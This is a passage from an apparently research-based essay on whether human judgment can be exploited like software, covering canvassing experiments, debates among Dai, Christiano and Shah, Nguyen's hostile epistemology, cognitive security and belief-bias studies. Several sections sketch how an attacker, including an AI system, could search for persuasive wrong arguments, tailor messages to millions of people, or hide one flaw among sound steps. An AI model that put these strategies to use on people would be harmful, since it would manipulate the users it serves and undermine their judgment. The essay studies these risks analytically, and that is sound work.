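|---|---|---|
| General election, last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| The same, visits and calls only, with the new studies | 0.58 | −0.50 to 1.66 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
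| Primary elections | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measures | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

Kalla and Broockman estimate that contact in the last two months before a general election persuades about one voter in 800, or one in 175 at their most optimistic. Poor canvassing does not explain the result, because the organization that did the canvassing also raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in a 2015 primary for mayor of Philadelphia.

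In Ohio in 2016, canvassers who visited voters around the end of August raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by about six points. The effect on those voters had disappeared by election day, and later visits by the same organization did not reproduce it. Kalla and Broockman argue that this is because, near an election, most people decide by party label and have already learned from the news any information they care to remember. Part of the resistance therefore comes from the setting. The same kinds of contact do affect votes on ballot measures, where people have no party label to guide them. An attacker would probably face weaker resistance from people who had not yet heard the other side.

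An average near zero can also hide effects that cancel out. If a message wins over three voters in a hundred and drives away another three, the average is zero although six people changed their minds. Kalla and Broockman found no type of voter who was reliably persuadable across elections. But Working America ran early experiments in several states to find which voters its canvassers could persuade, then concentrated on them. Kalla and Broockman (2017) reported in a brief for campaigns that in one state this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition. They caution in the main paper that the apparent exceptions may be flukes. If the gain is real, it came from the kind of search an attacker would conduct.

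### A ceiling on persuasive skill

Skeptics about superhuman persuasion think that persuasive skill has a fairly low ceiling, like skill at tic-tac-toe, where a player who makes no mistakes can always force a draw, however intelligent the opponent. In chess, the best players reliably beat merely good ones, and skill can keep accumulating because the game has fixed rules, a clear result and little luck. Persuaders, by contrast, deal with unpredictable people who push back, and often can't tell which words made the difference.

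The skeptics point out that famous politicians usually rise to power only once or twice, which suggests that they succeeded because they suited the times. Hypnosis works mainly on people who want it to work. They add that once a salesperson has a fairly low level of skill, success depends mostly on finding the right customers and making many attempts. These are observations rather than measurements, and participants in the same online discussion disputed some of them. One cited Lyndon Johnson as a politician with obviously extraordinary talent.

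Another participant accepted the argument for mass messages but rejected it for individual ones. If half the audience for a speech wants lower taxes and the other half wants more public spending, a politician who promises either will disappoint someone. In private, the politician could spend fifteen minutes with each voter and agree with all of them. An AI system could do the same with millions of people, using whatever they have written online. We can't tell from Kalla and Broockman's data whether this would work, because the canvassers followed a script, although they adapted it to the issue each voter cared about most.

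The sales example also supports the other side, because a ceiling on what one conversation can achieve does not limit the number of attempts.

Williams expects a limit to persuasion for a different reason. He thinks persuasion consists mostly of giving people evidence and arguments they find convincing, and that even a brilliant persuader may run out of good ones. He is less sure about influence that builds up over a long period, and declines to predict what a superintelligent system could do.

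### Can reasoning catch a bad intuition?

Rohin Shah thought that explicit reasoning weakened Wei Dai's comparison between people and image classifiers. Shah agreed that people's quick value judgments would probably go badly wrong in unfamiliar surroundings, but people can also reason step by step and recognize the limits of what they know. Human reasoning has worked in settings very different from those it evolved in, whereas a classifier can fail on a picture almost identical to one it gets right. So a person who feels drawn to a strange new ideology may stop and ask whether to trust that feeling.

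Dai replied that reasoning might reach the right answer given enough time and friendly discussion, but perhaps only for a few people, and that it is often wrong along the way. A conflict between intuition and reasoning can warn people by confusing them. But both go wrong together, with no warning, when people reason their way to what they already want to believe. People can also be so confident in one that they override the other. Even someone who notices the confusion may not know what is safe to do.

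Suppose intuition and reasoning each miss one bad argument in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one bad argument in a hundred gets past both. If they miss the same arguments, the second check adds nothing. An attacker who can search will look for arguments that both miss. Shah noted a similar problem in machine learning, where an altered picture that fools one system tends to fool differently built ones, so combining several systems mostly does not help. Shah agreed on balance that extremely persuasive wrong arguments probably exist.

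Sperber and Mercier's theory partly supports Dai. If people reason mainly to defend their own side, someone thinking alone will tend to find reasons for an intuition rather than flaws in it. The theory suggests that people do better when they discuss the question with someone who disagrees.

### Checks developed against human speakers

The evolutionary argument concerns listeners who faced other people, but Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, suggests that conversational AI may lack the cues that make listeners suspicious. A person usually needs knowledge to explain a difficult subject fluently, and needs to make an effort to pay close attention to someone else's problem. Listeners can also often tell when an adviser has something to sell. A chatbot easily produces fluent, attentive answers whether or not they are correct, and it has no visible stake in the outcome. Maynard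 calls these features "honest non-signals". The chatbot really has them, but they do not reveal what they would reveal about a person.

People discount an advertiser's boasts because they know that anyone can boast. It is less obvious that a long, personal and knowledgeable answer can be just as easy to produce. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) applies this point to Mercier, arguing that he is right about human speakers because a confident person who turns out to be wrong loses reputation. Training a model to produce what readers prefer reproduces the confident manner without that risk.

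Checking a claim against one's own beliefs should work equally well whoever makes it. Judging the source is harder when the usual signs of reliability are no longer informative. Weighing the reasons also becomes less useful if people ask the chatbot whether its own argument is good. Maynard is particularly concerned about this habit because it leaves the evaluation to the chatbot.

Maynard offers an argument with testable predictions but no new data, and acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the hypothesis directly. Some of the findings Maynard cites fit the hypothesis only loosely. One study of 666 people linked frequent use of AI to weaker critical thinking, but people who think less critically may simply use AI more. Trials in which AI-written messages changed attitudes do not show that the messages got past anyone's vigilance, since they may have contained better arguments. *Trust in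 AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) cites more relevant research, which found that people apply vigilance unevenly to AI and that fluent answers often weaken it, though people who know more about AI tend to be more skeptical.

Vigilance is also partly learned. People became warier of advertising over the twentieth century, and Maynard thinks they could learn to judge AI better too, especially if they know the subject, compare sources or repeatedly see a system make mistakes. Williams expects people to become resistant once they realize that others are using chatbots to persuade them. But people can only learn from the mistakes they discover. A traveler who gets the wrong departure time from a chatbot finds out at the station, while someone who reads a chatbot's summary of a court case may never learn that it left out the main point.

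## The case that the comparison with software misdescribes the mind

People who think the mind is exploitable and people who think it is hard to manipulate both assume that judgment can fail in roughly the way a program fails. A third group of writers doubts this, though several of them think that manipulation is common and getting worse.

### Nobody wrote a specification for the mind

Ginis and Klein, who use the comparison themselves, admit an important limit. Software has an intended function and human cognition does not, so it is much less clear where legitimate persuasion ends and exploitation begins. When FFmpeg writes outside its memory, all its programmers agree that it has failed. But suppose a woman watches a film shot secretly in a slaughterhouse and never eats meat again. A farmer may think the film exploited her by showing the worst ten minutes of the year, while an animal campaigner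 may think she finally saw what she had been paying for. The two could agree on every fact about the film and its effect on her and still disagree about whether anything went wrong.

The natural reply is that a person's own considered standards can serve as the specification. Christiano's test for unreasonably compelling arguments works this way, since the people who were persuaded are the ones who judge. In many cases the test gives a clear answer. The customer who bought the printer warranty rejects the decision after realizing what they forgot to ask, and almost anyone who has sent their savings to an impostor wishes they hadn't. A security condition also doesn't require a full specification. Programmers can know that a decoder must never write outside its memory without deciding how it should handle every damaged file. Similarly, people with very different ideas of a good life can agree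 that nobody should lose their savings to a fake bank clerk.

The reply appeals to the person's own standards, but it does not settle which standards to use when someone's reflection and instincts conflict. Dai once described moral and philosophical reflection as one of the safety mechanisms built into human beings. A commenter called cousin_it felt the opposite, that reflection is "divergent and unsafe" and that instincts are the safety check. The commenter imagined someone whose grand theory of society requires killing a whole class of people, but whose gut feeling is that this is wrong. That person should follow their gut. But someone brought up to feel disgust at marriages between races may reason their way out of it, and in that case the reasoning should prevail.

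Standards also change through argument. If harm is judged by the standards a person held beforehand, a recruit to an abusive sect has been harmed. But so has a woman who grew up in such a sect and whose cousin slowly argued her out of it, because she has ended up in a state she once dreaded. If harm is judged by the standards a person holds afterwards, the cousin did no harm, but neither did any recruiter thorough enough to win the recruit's approval.

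One could ask instead what she would endorse after unlimited reflection. Christiano considered whether an attacker might construct an argument that convinces someone and still seems convincing when they examine how they evaluated it, and again when they examine that examination. He found it very hard to think of a plausible example, and was not sure it would be right to call such an argument unreasonable. If the argument passes every check a person has, it could be called unreasonable only by somebody else's standard.

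Manipulation is also difficult to detect in practice. Ginis and Klein point out that missing money is obvious, whereas people whose beliefs have shifted typically come up with a justification afterwards, if they notice the change at all. An investigator who asks them whether they endorse their new belief may hear only that justification.

The objection is far more serious for Dai's claim that people's values have something like security flaws than it is for questions of fact. How strongly a neighbor's anecdote supports the claim that a supplement prevents colds, for example, does not depend on what anyone wants out of life.

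### How can values be wrong by their own lights?

A reader of Dai's post on human safety problems asked what that claim could mean. An image classifier that labels a turtle a rifle is wrong because the picture shows a turtle. But we judge whether an outcome is good for a person by that person's own values, and it is hard to see how those values could fail to match themselves. They might fail to match an objective morality, if there is one, but then an AI system should presumably follow that morality and not the person.

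Dai had no formal answer, but argued informally that people's value judgments are close to random outside the small range of situations where they behave sensibly. It would be a mistake to treat those near-random judgments as someone's real values and then try to satisfy them as fully as possible.

The reader was not satisfied, because a horse has a weight whatever the scale shows, but in the reader's view there is no further fact about value behind a person's judgments. The reader argued that all basic values are arbitrary, in the sense that nothing deeper justifies them. The reader also expected to be indifferent between two completely alien situations, which is different from ranking them at random.

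Dai replied that some values are less arbitrary than others. Values about familiar situations that someone learned as a child, or values with a deep philosophical justification, can more plausibly be called the person's own than a value that exists because a cosmic ray hit their brain. A random extrapolation to unfamiliar situations is more like the value caused by the cosmic ray. Dai also conceded to the reader that people's values apply to their mental models of the world rather than to the world directly, so in a sufficiently alien situation they may fail to form a model and have no judgment at all.

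That concession moves part of the problem from values to beliefs, where it is easier to handle. Dai suggested that many ineffective charities may work like adversarial examples against the part of the mind that estimates how much good an action does. A donor who wants to help children but gives to a charity that helps none has made a mistake by their own standards, and recognizing the mistake doesn't require a theory of objective value.

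We can look for noise in the remaining cases without first knowing the right answer. Christiano suggested asking the same judge many variants of a question, with the details changed at random. Suppose someone approves of merging a thousand people into a single mind when the question uses the word "union", but rejects it when the question uses the word "loss". The two answers cannot both express a settled value. This method fits Dai's picture well, but it detects only unstable judgments, and a devoted member of a sect may give the same answer however the question is worded.

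Another commenter argued that if people can never recognize the inputs that corrupt their values, the problem is hopeless, and that if they can, as many recognize an addiction to social media, they are immune. But people can recognize a bad input and still fail to resist it, and they often recognize it late. A gambler, for example, may understand what happened only after losing the house.

### Shortcuts that finite minds need

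C. Thi Nguyen raises a different objection in *Hostile Epistemology*, a 2022 lecture to philosophers. Nguyen thinks human judgment is full of exploitable openings but denies that they are flaws.

Nguyen objects to explaining false beliefs by bad character. The philosopher Quassim Cassam gives the example of Oliver, who believes that government agents destroyed the World Trade Center with explosives. Cassam says Oliver believes this because he is gullible, cynical and prejudiced. Cassam also allows for cognitive defects, which, like blindness, obstruct knowledge but are no one's fault. Nguyen argues that vice and defect are not the only possible explanations. He says much of what makes people exploitable comes from doing the best they can with limited time and attention.

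In one week Nguyen did not check the new vitamins he had bought for his children, the background of a doctor he saw at a clinic, or whether his university's updated spreadsheet was still calculating grades correctly. Nobody could check everything like this, so everyone needs rules of thumb. One of his is that the better a bottle's label looks, the worse the drink, because many new companies spend their effort on marketing. The rule is quick and mostly right, but it made him miss a very good local rye for years, because its label looked good only because the distiller's sibling was an artist. Any company that learned of the rule could also exploit it by printing a plain label.

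Trust creates openings of the same kind. Nguyen's wife is a chemist who specializes in one method of analyzing organic compounds, and she relies on statistical software that she could not check herself. People need experts because they lack the experts' knowledge, and for the same reason they cannot fully verify who the experts are. If they rely on universities and professional bodies to vet the experts, they must still decide which institutions to trust. Oliver may have followed institutions that looked reliable to him, as everybody does.

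Demanding that experts explain everything to the public would not solve the problem. Some would invent reasons the public could follow, and others would restrict themselves to actions they could justify to people without their training. Nguyen wants some transparency because the public would be helpless against corrupt experts without it, but he thinks total transparency would destroy much of what makes expertise useful.

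### Counterfeit clarity

Nguyen's most detailed example concerns the decision to stop thinking about something. People can't investigate every question fully, even to find out which ones need it, so they need a rough signal that they have thought enough. In *The seductions of clarity*, Nguyen proposes that one such signal is the feeling of clarity, meaning the feeling that usually comes with understanding. On his account, people keep thinking while they feel confused and feel able to move on once the matter seems clear.

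Someone who understands a subject can more easily see how the facts connect, sort new cases into categories, produce explanations and pass them on to others. A manipulator who wants people to accept a system of ideas should therefore make all of this feel easy. A conspiracy theory does this very well, because one hidden enemy explains a lost election, a hostile newspaper and a skeptical scientist. An honest theorist has to fit the facts, which are often untidy, while the manipulator can adjust everything for effect. Nguyen compares this to his mother's explanation that fast food tasted better than her cooking because she also had to make her food nutritious.

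The imitation only has to produce a feeling of clarity before the listener reaches the flaws. People may still reopen the question if the theory leads them into obvious errors, so a careful manipulator also tells them that outsiders will attack the theory and that these outsiders are corrupt. When the attacks come, they confirm the prediction. Believers also find the attacks easy and satisfying to explain away, which gives them more of the feeling of clarity that made them stop inquiring.

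Some experiments support part of this account. People are more likely to accept a statement if it is familiar or printed in a legible font. The psychologists Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach calculated that relying on such ease is sensible when most of the statements a person meets are true. But a manipulator can choose which statements to polish. Suppose 80 percent of the claims that reach someone are true, and that 60 percent of the true claims and 30 percent of the false ones feel easy. An easy claim is then true with probability

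0.48 / (0.48 + 0.06) ≈ 0.89,

so ease is a good sign. If manipulators polish the false claims until 90 percent of them feel easy, the probability falls to 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.18), or about 0.73. An easy claim is now less likely to be true than one picked at random.

Believing a sentence in a clear font is very different from adopting a worldview, however, and Nguyen calls his account a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work. His main cases are political echo chambers and the simple scores that institutions use to measure complicated things such as education. His account fits both, but other explanations would too. People may join an echo chamber for companionship, or because it defends what they already believed, and find its theory clear only later.

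A threat model that starts by asking who the attacker is can miss harms that nobody intends. A food company that keeps whichever recipe sells best may end up exploiting people's taste for sugar and salt without setting out to. A university may adopt a single score for teaching to compare departments, and then find that everyone has stopped asking whether the score measures good teaching. Ginis and Klein similarly describe recommendation systems that learn what holds people's attention without anyone deciding to manipulate them.

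### Why Nguyen rejects invulnerability as a goal

Nguyen largely agrees on the facts with those who think people are exploitable. He thinks people have weaknesses, that trial and error can find them, and that ordinary care will not remove them all. He disagrees about what to aim for. The repair to FFmpeg barely affected people with real videos, but a person who gave up shortcuts and trust would lose most of what they know.

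People can replace one shortcut with another, but the new one leaves them vulnerable in a different way. Nguyen compares this to a fighter with a shield, who exposes one side by covering the other. He grew suspicious of slick, over-produced talks, then noticed a flood of videos of people speaking into webcams from basements, and is now growing suspicious of those too. When shoppers learned to look for sugar near the top of ingredient lists, food companies began using several kinds of sugar, each in a small enough amount to appear lower down. Nguyen expects this contest to go on forever.

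An engineer could accept nearly all of this. Nguyen's argument shows that a finite mind will always have some opening, so it is a strong objection to the absolute security conditions. It does not show that the openings are easy to find or that they lead to serious harm, so it does not rule out the graded conditions. A rule that takes a manipulator a year of work to defeat is much better than one that takes an afternoon, even if neither lasts.

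Nguyen's aim is closer to recovery than to resistance. He borrows the philosopher William Wimsatt's idea that limited beings should act on imperfect theories and use their mistakes to improve those theories. This works best where mistakes are easy to see. Engineers with a bad theory of bridges will find out when the bridges fall down, but people with a bad theory of morality get no such clear sign, and a manipulator can hide the evidence even where it exists.

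### Different remedies

Christiano remarked that the remedies for people differ from those in machine learning. Researchers can train an image classifier on millions of altered pictures, build a second system to detect the alterations, or switch to a method of classification that is harder to fool. They can also restore an earlier copy of the classifier if a repair makes things worse, but nobody can return a person to the state they were in before an argument. A person can, however, sleep on a decision or call a friend, and a legislature can make swindling a crime. Christiano had broader measures like these in mind for people, such as policies that help them deliberate well or that reduce outside pressure on their values.

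Dai could reply that a comparison can describe a problem correctly without supplying a solution. The main lesson Dai drew from it was that people deserve much less trust in unfamiliar situations than they usually get, and that lesson holds despite Christiano's objection. The objection has more force against Dai's hope that the comparison would also suggest technical ways of attacking the problem.

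Ginis and Klein add that human attention, unlike software, has no owners who will pay to protect it. They would like a shared registry of manipulation techniques, modeled on the databases of software flaws. But the registry would have to include repetition, flattery and moving personal stories, which good teachers also use. Each entry would therefore have to define when its technique is illegitimate, and that requires the missing specification.

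### Minds as territory

If nobody owns attention, the state may offer to defend it. Military institutions already describe the mind as a place where conflicts happen. According to *Rethinking Cognitive Security*, the Pentagon has begun developing "cognitive warfare capabilities", China's army has made operations in the "cognitive domain" a strategic priority, and Japan's national security strategy highlights the same domain. Giordano (2026), in *Substrate Vulnerability*, published by the US National Defense University, describes the biological, psychological and social factors in human behavior as "opportune targets of influence". The preprint *Cognitive Security* defines cognitive security as having "trusted boundaries" around cognitive assets. EUISS's *Smoke and mirrors* (2025), a brief from the European Union's security research institute, presents it as a response to covert political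 warfare.

Someone has to decide what may cross a boundary, and much of what crosses into a mind is speech. Critics therefore worry that such defenses will give governments control over what people may hear. Buzzell (2023), in *The Ethics of Cognitive Security*, examines the charge that these defenses are illiberal and the related charge of epistemic paternalism, which means managing what people hear for the good of their own beliefs. Buzzell largely dismisses the second charge for defensive measures, but sees a serious difficulty in carrying them out. Hostile campaigns often spread distrust and division instead of plain falsehoods, and a democracy has to inhibit these effects while protecting legitimate skepticism and ordinary disagreement, which can look just like them.

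The danger extends beyond governments, because anyone who regards another person's values as a malfunction can come to see changing them without consent as a repair. Dai said in the discussion about values that it might be acceptable to manipulate people whose values were very likely wrong, such as those who care only about the glory of their god, especially if they were trying to manipulate others.

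None of this shows that minds are safe, and not every defense involves deciding what people may hear. Ginis and Klein point to existing safeguards on advertising to children, financial services and medical claims. A rule requiring lenders to state the interest rate, for example, restricts lenders but leaves borrowers free to listen to anyone.

Buzzell would replace the picture of a guarded boundary with an ecological one, in which people depend on a shared information environment as they depend on clean water. Governments would ask what keeps that environment healthy and deal with the causes of pollution, instead of removing bad items one by one. Filtering is often too slow. In October 2023, conflicting reports about an attack on a hospital in Gaza spread around the world within hours, and days later many people rejected the evidence because they distrusted its sources. But Buzzell accepts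 that treating causes might require more interference than filtering, and "healthy" needs a definition, as "secure" did. Buzzell quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's admission, from some thirty years earlier, that nobody knows what a well-functioning marketplace of ideas would look like.

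## Can a person reject every bad argument?

The first security condition is that no argument should raise a person's confidence in a claim beyond what the argument supports. Someone who never changes their mind meets this condition, but it is harder to say whether a person could meet it and still learn from good arguments. The best chance of doing both is in deductive logic, because its rules are exact.

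### What a proof checker guarantees

An argument is valid if its conclusion is true in every possible situation in which its premises are true. First-order logic is the standard formal language for such arguments, with symbols for "and", "not", "all" and "some" and for properties and relations. Every valid argument in this language has a proof, a finite list of lines in which each line is a premise or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A computer can therefore confirm any valid argument by generating every proof from its premises, shortest first, until one reaches the conclusion.

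If an argument is invalid, a computer's search for a proof may never end. After a year without a proof, the argument might be invalid, or its shortest proof might take another year to reach. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can sort all first-order arguments into valid and invalid, so nobody can calculate how long the computer must search before it can safely declare an argument of a given length invalid.

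A checker that accepts only completed proofs avoids the search. It reads line by line and rejects the argument at the first line that does not follow. If its rules are sound and its code has no bugs, it will never accept an invalid argument, no matter who wrote the argument or how long they worked on it. But it also rejects valid arguments that come without a proof, including many that any competent mathematician would accept.

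The guarantee also covers only the step from premises to conclusion. A swindler can argue that every investor in a fund doubles their money within a year, that you are about to invest in it, and that you will therefore double your money. The argument is valid, but the first premise is a lie.

### Why evidence is different

A valid argument stays valid whatever else you learn, because its premises guarantee its conclusion. But evidence can stop supporting a claim when you learn more. A wet street supports the claim that it rained, until you learn that a street-cleaning truck has just gone by.

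Suppose a company shows a doctor three trials in which its new drug beat a placebo. A drug that works succeeds in 80 percent of such trials, and a useless one succeeds in 5 percent by luck. If the company ran only these three trials, the results are (0.80/0.05)³ = 4,096 times as likely for a working drug as for a useless one. A doctor who began 10 percent sure that the drug works should now be about 99.8 percent sure.

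Now suppose the company ran 60 trials and showed the doctor three successes. A useless drug would produce at least three successes about 58 percent of the time, and a working drug almost always would. The doctor has learned only that the company had three successes to show, which is about 1.7 times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't. The doctor should be about 16 percent sure that the drug works.

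The three reports are identical in both cases, and every word in them may be true. A checker given only the reports cannot tell the cases apart, because they differ in what the company left out. The doctor has to judge that from what they know about drug companies. To measure correctly how well the reports support the conclusion, a program would need all the relevant knowledge the doctor has and the weight each item deserves. Arguments from evidence therefore have no equivalent of a completed proof, which contains everything a checker needs.

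### What people do with simple arguments

People rarely see formal proofs. They usually judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems to follow, and psychologists have studied this judgment with syllogisms, which are arguments about three categories with two premises and a conclusion. Mistakes on syllogisms can't be blamed on the limits of logic, because a computer can settle any syllogism by checking at most 256 situations. Anything is either in or out of each category, which makes eight kinds of thing, and each kind either exists or doesn't, which makes 2⁸ = 256 situations.

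Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, tested how far people judge a syllogism by its logic and how far by whether they believe its conclusion. Suppose that nothing addictive is inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which most people doubt. Most people believe that some addictive things are not cigarettes, but this does not follow, because the premises could both be true even if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things. They swapped the categories to produce valid and invalid arguments with both believable and unbelievable conclusions.

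Most participants read each problem inside a passage of about 80 words that resembled a news article. They had to say whether the conclusion followed if everything in the passage was true. The table gives the percentage who accepted each kind of argument.

| Experiment | Participants | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
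| 1 | 24 | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| 2 | 64 | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| 3 | 32 | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

People accepted more valid arguments than invalid ones overall, but they also accepted far more believable conclusions than unbelievable ones, a tendency psychologists call belief bias. This bias appeared in the second experiment whether or not participants saw the surrounding passage and whether or not they had to explain their answers. In the third, the instructions stressed twice that participants should answer "yes" only if the conclusion followed logically, but they still accepted two thirds of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions. They answered correctly about 92 percent of the time when logic and belief agreed and 43 percent when the two conflicted.

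Later studies found similar results. *Is clinical, musculoskeletal pain associated with poorer logical reasoning?* (2021) reports that participants given a short version of the task answered correctly 99 percent of the time when logic and belief agreed and 55 percent when they conflicted. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024) reports a similar bias in AI systems, so a person who asks a chatbot to check an argument may get an answer affected by the same bias.

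The third experiment also gave each participant two logically equivalent versions of the valid but unbelievable problem. Of the 16 people who accepted one version, nine accepted the other. Of the 16 who rejected it, eight accepted the other. A person's answer to one version therefore barely predicted their answer to the other. This comparison was small and did not test bad arguments, but if judgments of those are equally unstable, someone who rejects a bad argument may later accept a reworded version of it.

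The last column matters most for the security condition, because a manipulator usually wants to change what people believe. Participants rejected roughly nine in ten invalid arguments for conclusions they doubted, but they also rejected between 38 and 54 percent of the valid ones. Rejecting a valid argument can be sensible outside the laboratory. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (2024) includes a valid syllogism that some wolves fly, because some wolves have long forelimbs and all animals with long forelimbs fly. Anyone who knows that wolves don't fly has good reason to reject a premise. The results also suggest that an attacker can get around this protection by leading someone to an unwelcome conclusion through a series of smaller conclusions, each of which already seems believable.

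### Stricter is not the same as better

A person who accepts fewer bad arguments may have become better at recognizing them, or may simply be accepting fewer arguments of every kind. Signal detection theory, a statistical method used in psychology to study perception and memory, distinguishes these two possibilities. It assumes that a person accepts every argument whose apparent strength exceeds some threshold. Good arguments seem stronger on average, but some bad arguments seem stronger than some good ones. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime") and measures how well the person tells good arguments from bad.

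| Listener | Good arguments accepted | Bad arguments accepted |
|---|---|---|
| d′ = 1, threshold halfway between the averages | 69% | 31% |
| d′ = 1, threshold one standard deviation higher | 31% | 7% |
| d′ = 3, threshold halfway between the averages | 93% | 7% |

The listeners in the last two rows are equally hard to fool, but one accepts three times as many good arguments as the other. Someone who has just heard a lecture about manipulation may move from the first row to the second and feel much safer without having learned to tell good arguments from bad. With d′ = 1, a person who seeks near-perfect security by being strict enough to accept only one bad argument in a million will accept only about one good argument in 11,500. An attacker who searches long enough may still find a bad argument that this person accepts.

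The gap between how often people accept valid and invalid arguments can change when only the threshold moves. In the first two rows above, it shrinks from 38 points to 24, although d′ stays the same. Many researchers take the wider gap that Evans and colleagues found for conclusions people doubt as evidence that people reason better about them, but a different threshold could also produce it. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) therefore reanalyzed 22 studies in which 993 participants had rated their confidence in each answer. It found that believability does not in general affect how well people tell valid syllogisms from invalid ones, although the effect seems to depend on a person's reasoning ability.

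The third experiment by Evans and colleagues suggests the opposite. Its overall percentages give a d′ of about 0.9 for believable conclusions and 1.6 for unbelievable ones. But that calculation pools people and problems that may differ a great deal. The reanalysis deserves more weight because it allows for such differences and covers about thirty times as many people.

People may lower their threshold for accepting conclusions they like, or their belief may make every argument for such a conclusion seem stronger by the same amount. Trippas and colleagues do not choose between these explanations, because the data are consistent with both. In either case, a manipulator can make an argument more acceptable without improving it, by choosing a conclusion that the audience already likes.

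### One flaw among fifty steps

Real arguments often have many steps. Suppose a listener has a 2 percent chance of missing the flaw in any flawed step. If an argument has 50 steps and all of them are flawed, the chance of missing at least one flaw is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. But noticing a single flaw is enough to reject the argument, so the listener would accept it only after missing all 50. The chance of that is 0.02⁵⁰, or about one in 10⁸⁵.

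An attacker does far better by hiding one decisive flaw among 50 sound steps. The listener then has a 2 percent chance of missing the flaw, and adding sound steps doesn't change that chance unless the listener gets tired. If the attacker sends 50 such arguments, each with a different flaw, the chance that the listener accepts at least one is again about 64 percent.

These figures assume that every flaw is equally easy to miss. But a listener who misses 2 percent of flaws on average might catch 49 kinds every time and never catch the fiftieth. An attacker who discovers the fiftieth kind will succeed with every argument that uses it.

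Careful listeners also reject sound arguments by mistake. Someone who wrongly objects to 2 percent of sound steps will reject about 64 percent of sound 50-step arguments. If they object more readily in order to catch more flaws, they will reject even more sound arguments.

An argument from evidence can go wrong even when no step looks bad. Suppose an argument has 50 steps, each 95 percent likely to be right if the earlier ones are, and the conclusion depends on all of them. The chance that every step is right is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent. A listener who rounds each 95 percent up to certainty will end up certain of a conclusion that is probably unsupported.

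### Refusing to be convinced

If checking the steps is unreliable, a person can refuse to be persuaded by certain arguments. The blogger Scott Alexander defends this policy in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, on Slate Star Codex. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote the chronology of the ancient world, and thought he was obviously right. Then he read the rebuttals and thought they were obviously right, and the same happened with the replies to the rebuttals, and so on for several rounds.

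Alexander escaped by reading other eccentric historians. One traced Noah's flood to the fall of Atlantis, another to a change in the Earth's orbit, and another to a meteor strike. All of them seemed to have proved their case, but they could not all be right. He concluded that his own sense of being convinced was worthless on questions of ancient history, and that he should believe the professors of archaeology.

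Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, supports this conclusion. It says that

odds after hearing the argument = odds before × P(convincing case | true) / P(convincing case | false).

Suppose the odds that a theory of ancient history is true are 1 to 1,000. If 90 percent of true theories and 90 percent of false ones come with a case that would convince Alexander, such a case should not change the odds. If 90 percent of true theories but only 30 percent of false ones do, it should raise the odds to 3 to 1,000, which is still very unlikely. In signal detection terms, Alexander's d′ in ancient history, his ability to tell true theories from false ones, is close to zero, so no threshold for accepting a case would help him.

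Alexander refuses in this way only when he knows little about a field and its arguments are notoriously deceptive. He thinks most people need to refuse much more often, because a clever politician, businessman or romantic partner could otherwise talk them into anything. So they reject whatever sounds weird. He admits that this can lead them to reject true claims, since in some circles it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work. He also thinks that people who never learn to refuse are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but that only they can discover that something basic and widely accepted is wrong.

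A law student who commented on the essay offered a case in which refusal may have worked. In *Buck v. Bell*, the US Supreme Court upheld a compulsory sterilization law at a time when eugenics had many persuasive legal and scientific defenders. The only dissenter was Pierce Butler, a conservative Catholic who gave no reasons. The student could not tell whether Butler's religion, his stubbornness or luck led him to the right answer. Refusal can protect someone who has no counterargument, but the same stubbornness would have helped Butler just as much if he had been defending a bad law.

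The philosopher Jeremy Fantl makes a stronger claim in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), arguing that people can sometimes know that an argument is misleading even if they find each step compelling and cannot say what is wrong. This is hard to deny in easy cases. For example, a student who sees an algebraic "proof" that 1 = 2 knows that it contains a mistake before finding the line that divides by zero. Fantl extends the point to controversial questions and concludes that people should often not be open-minded toward arguments against what they know.

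The danger is that everyone who feels sure will claim this right. The philosopher Saul Kripke's dogmatism paradox shows how easily the reasoning extends to other cases. Suppose you know that your friend did not steal from you. Any evidence that she did must then be misleading, because it points to something false. You don't want to be misled, so it seems you should decide now to ignore all such evidence.

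Gilbert Harman, another philosopher, replied that new evidence can destroy knowledge. If a bank record shows your missing money arriving in your friend's account, you may no longer know that she is innocent, and then you can't use that knowledge to dismiss the record. Suppose you were 99 percent sure she was innocent, and the record is 200 times as likely if she stole the money as if she didn't. The odds that she is innocent fall from 99:1 to 99:200, so you should now be about 33 percent sure. Harman's reply doesn't apply to someone who refuses to look at the record, because that person never sees the evidence and so stays confident whether or not the friend is a thief.

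Alexander refuses because, in some fields, arguments for false theories are as convincing as arguments for true ones. This reason survives the paradox because it does not depend on being certain. A bank record is different, since innocent people rarely have records like that. But if a skilled forger supplied the record, you would be about as likely to see it whether or not your friend was guilty, so you could reasonably ignore it. A person who refuses selectively therefore has to judge where their own judgment is unreliable, and a manipulator can try to mislead them about that too.

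### Judging an argument in pieces

As a remedy, Christiano suggests splitting an argument among many judges, or many copies of one judge. Some would look at small pieces. Others would see only a summary, such as "conclusion X, from premises A and B", and decide how to evaluate it and which questions to send to other judges.

Suppose a friendly roofer tells a homeowner that the roof next door is the same age as theirs and leaks, so theirs will leak by winter. The roofer adds that the crew can start only today. One judge would assess how strongly one leaking roof predicts another, and a second would decide whether the crew's schedule is relevant to the state of the roof. Neither would meet the roofer or feel pressed for time. The method could reduce belief bias in the same way, because a judge who sees only that no A are B and some C are B would not know that the argument is about whether cigarettes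 are addictive.

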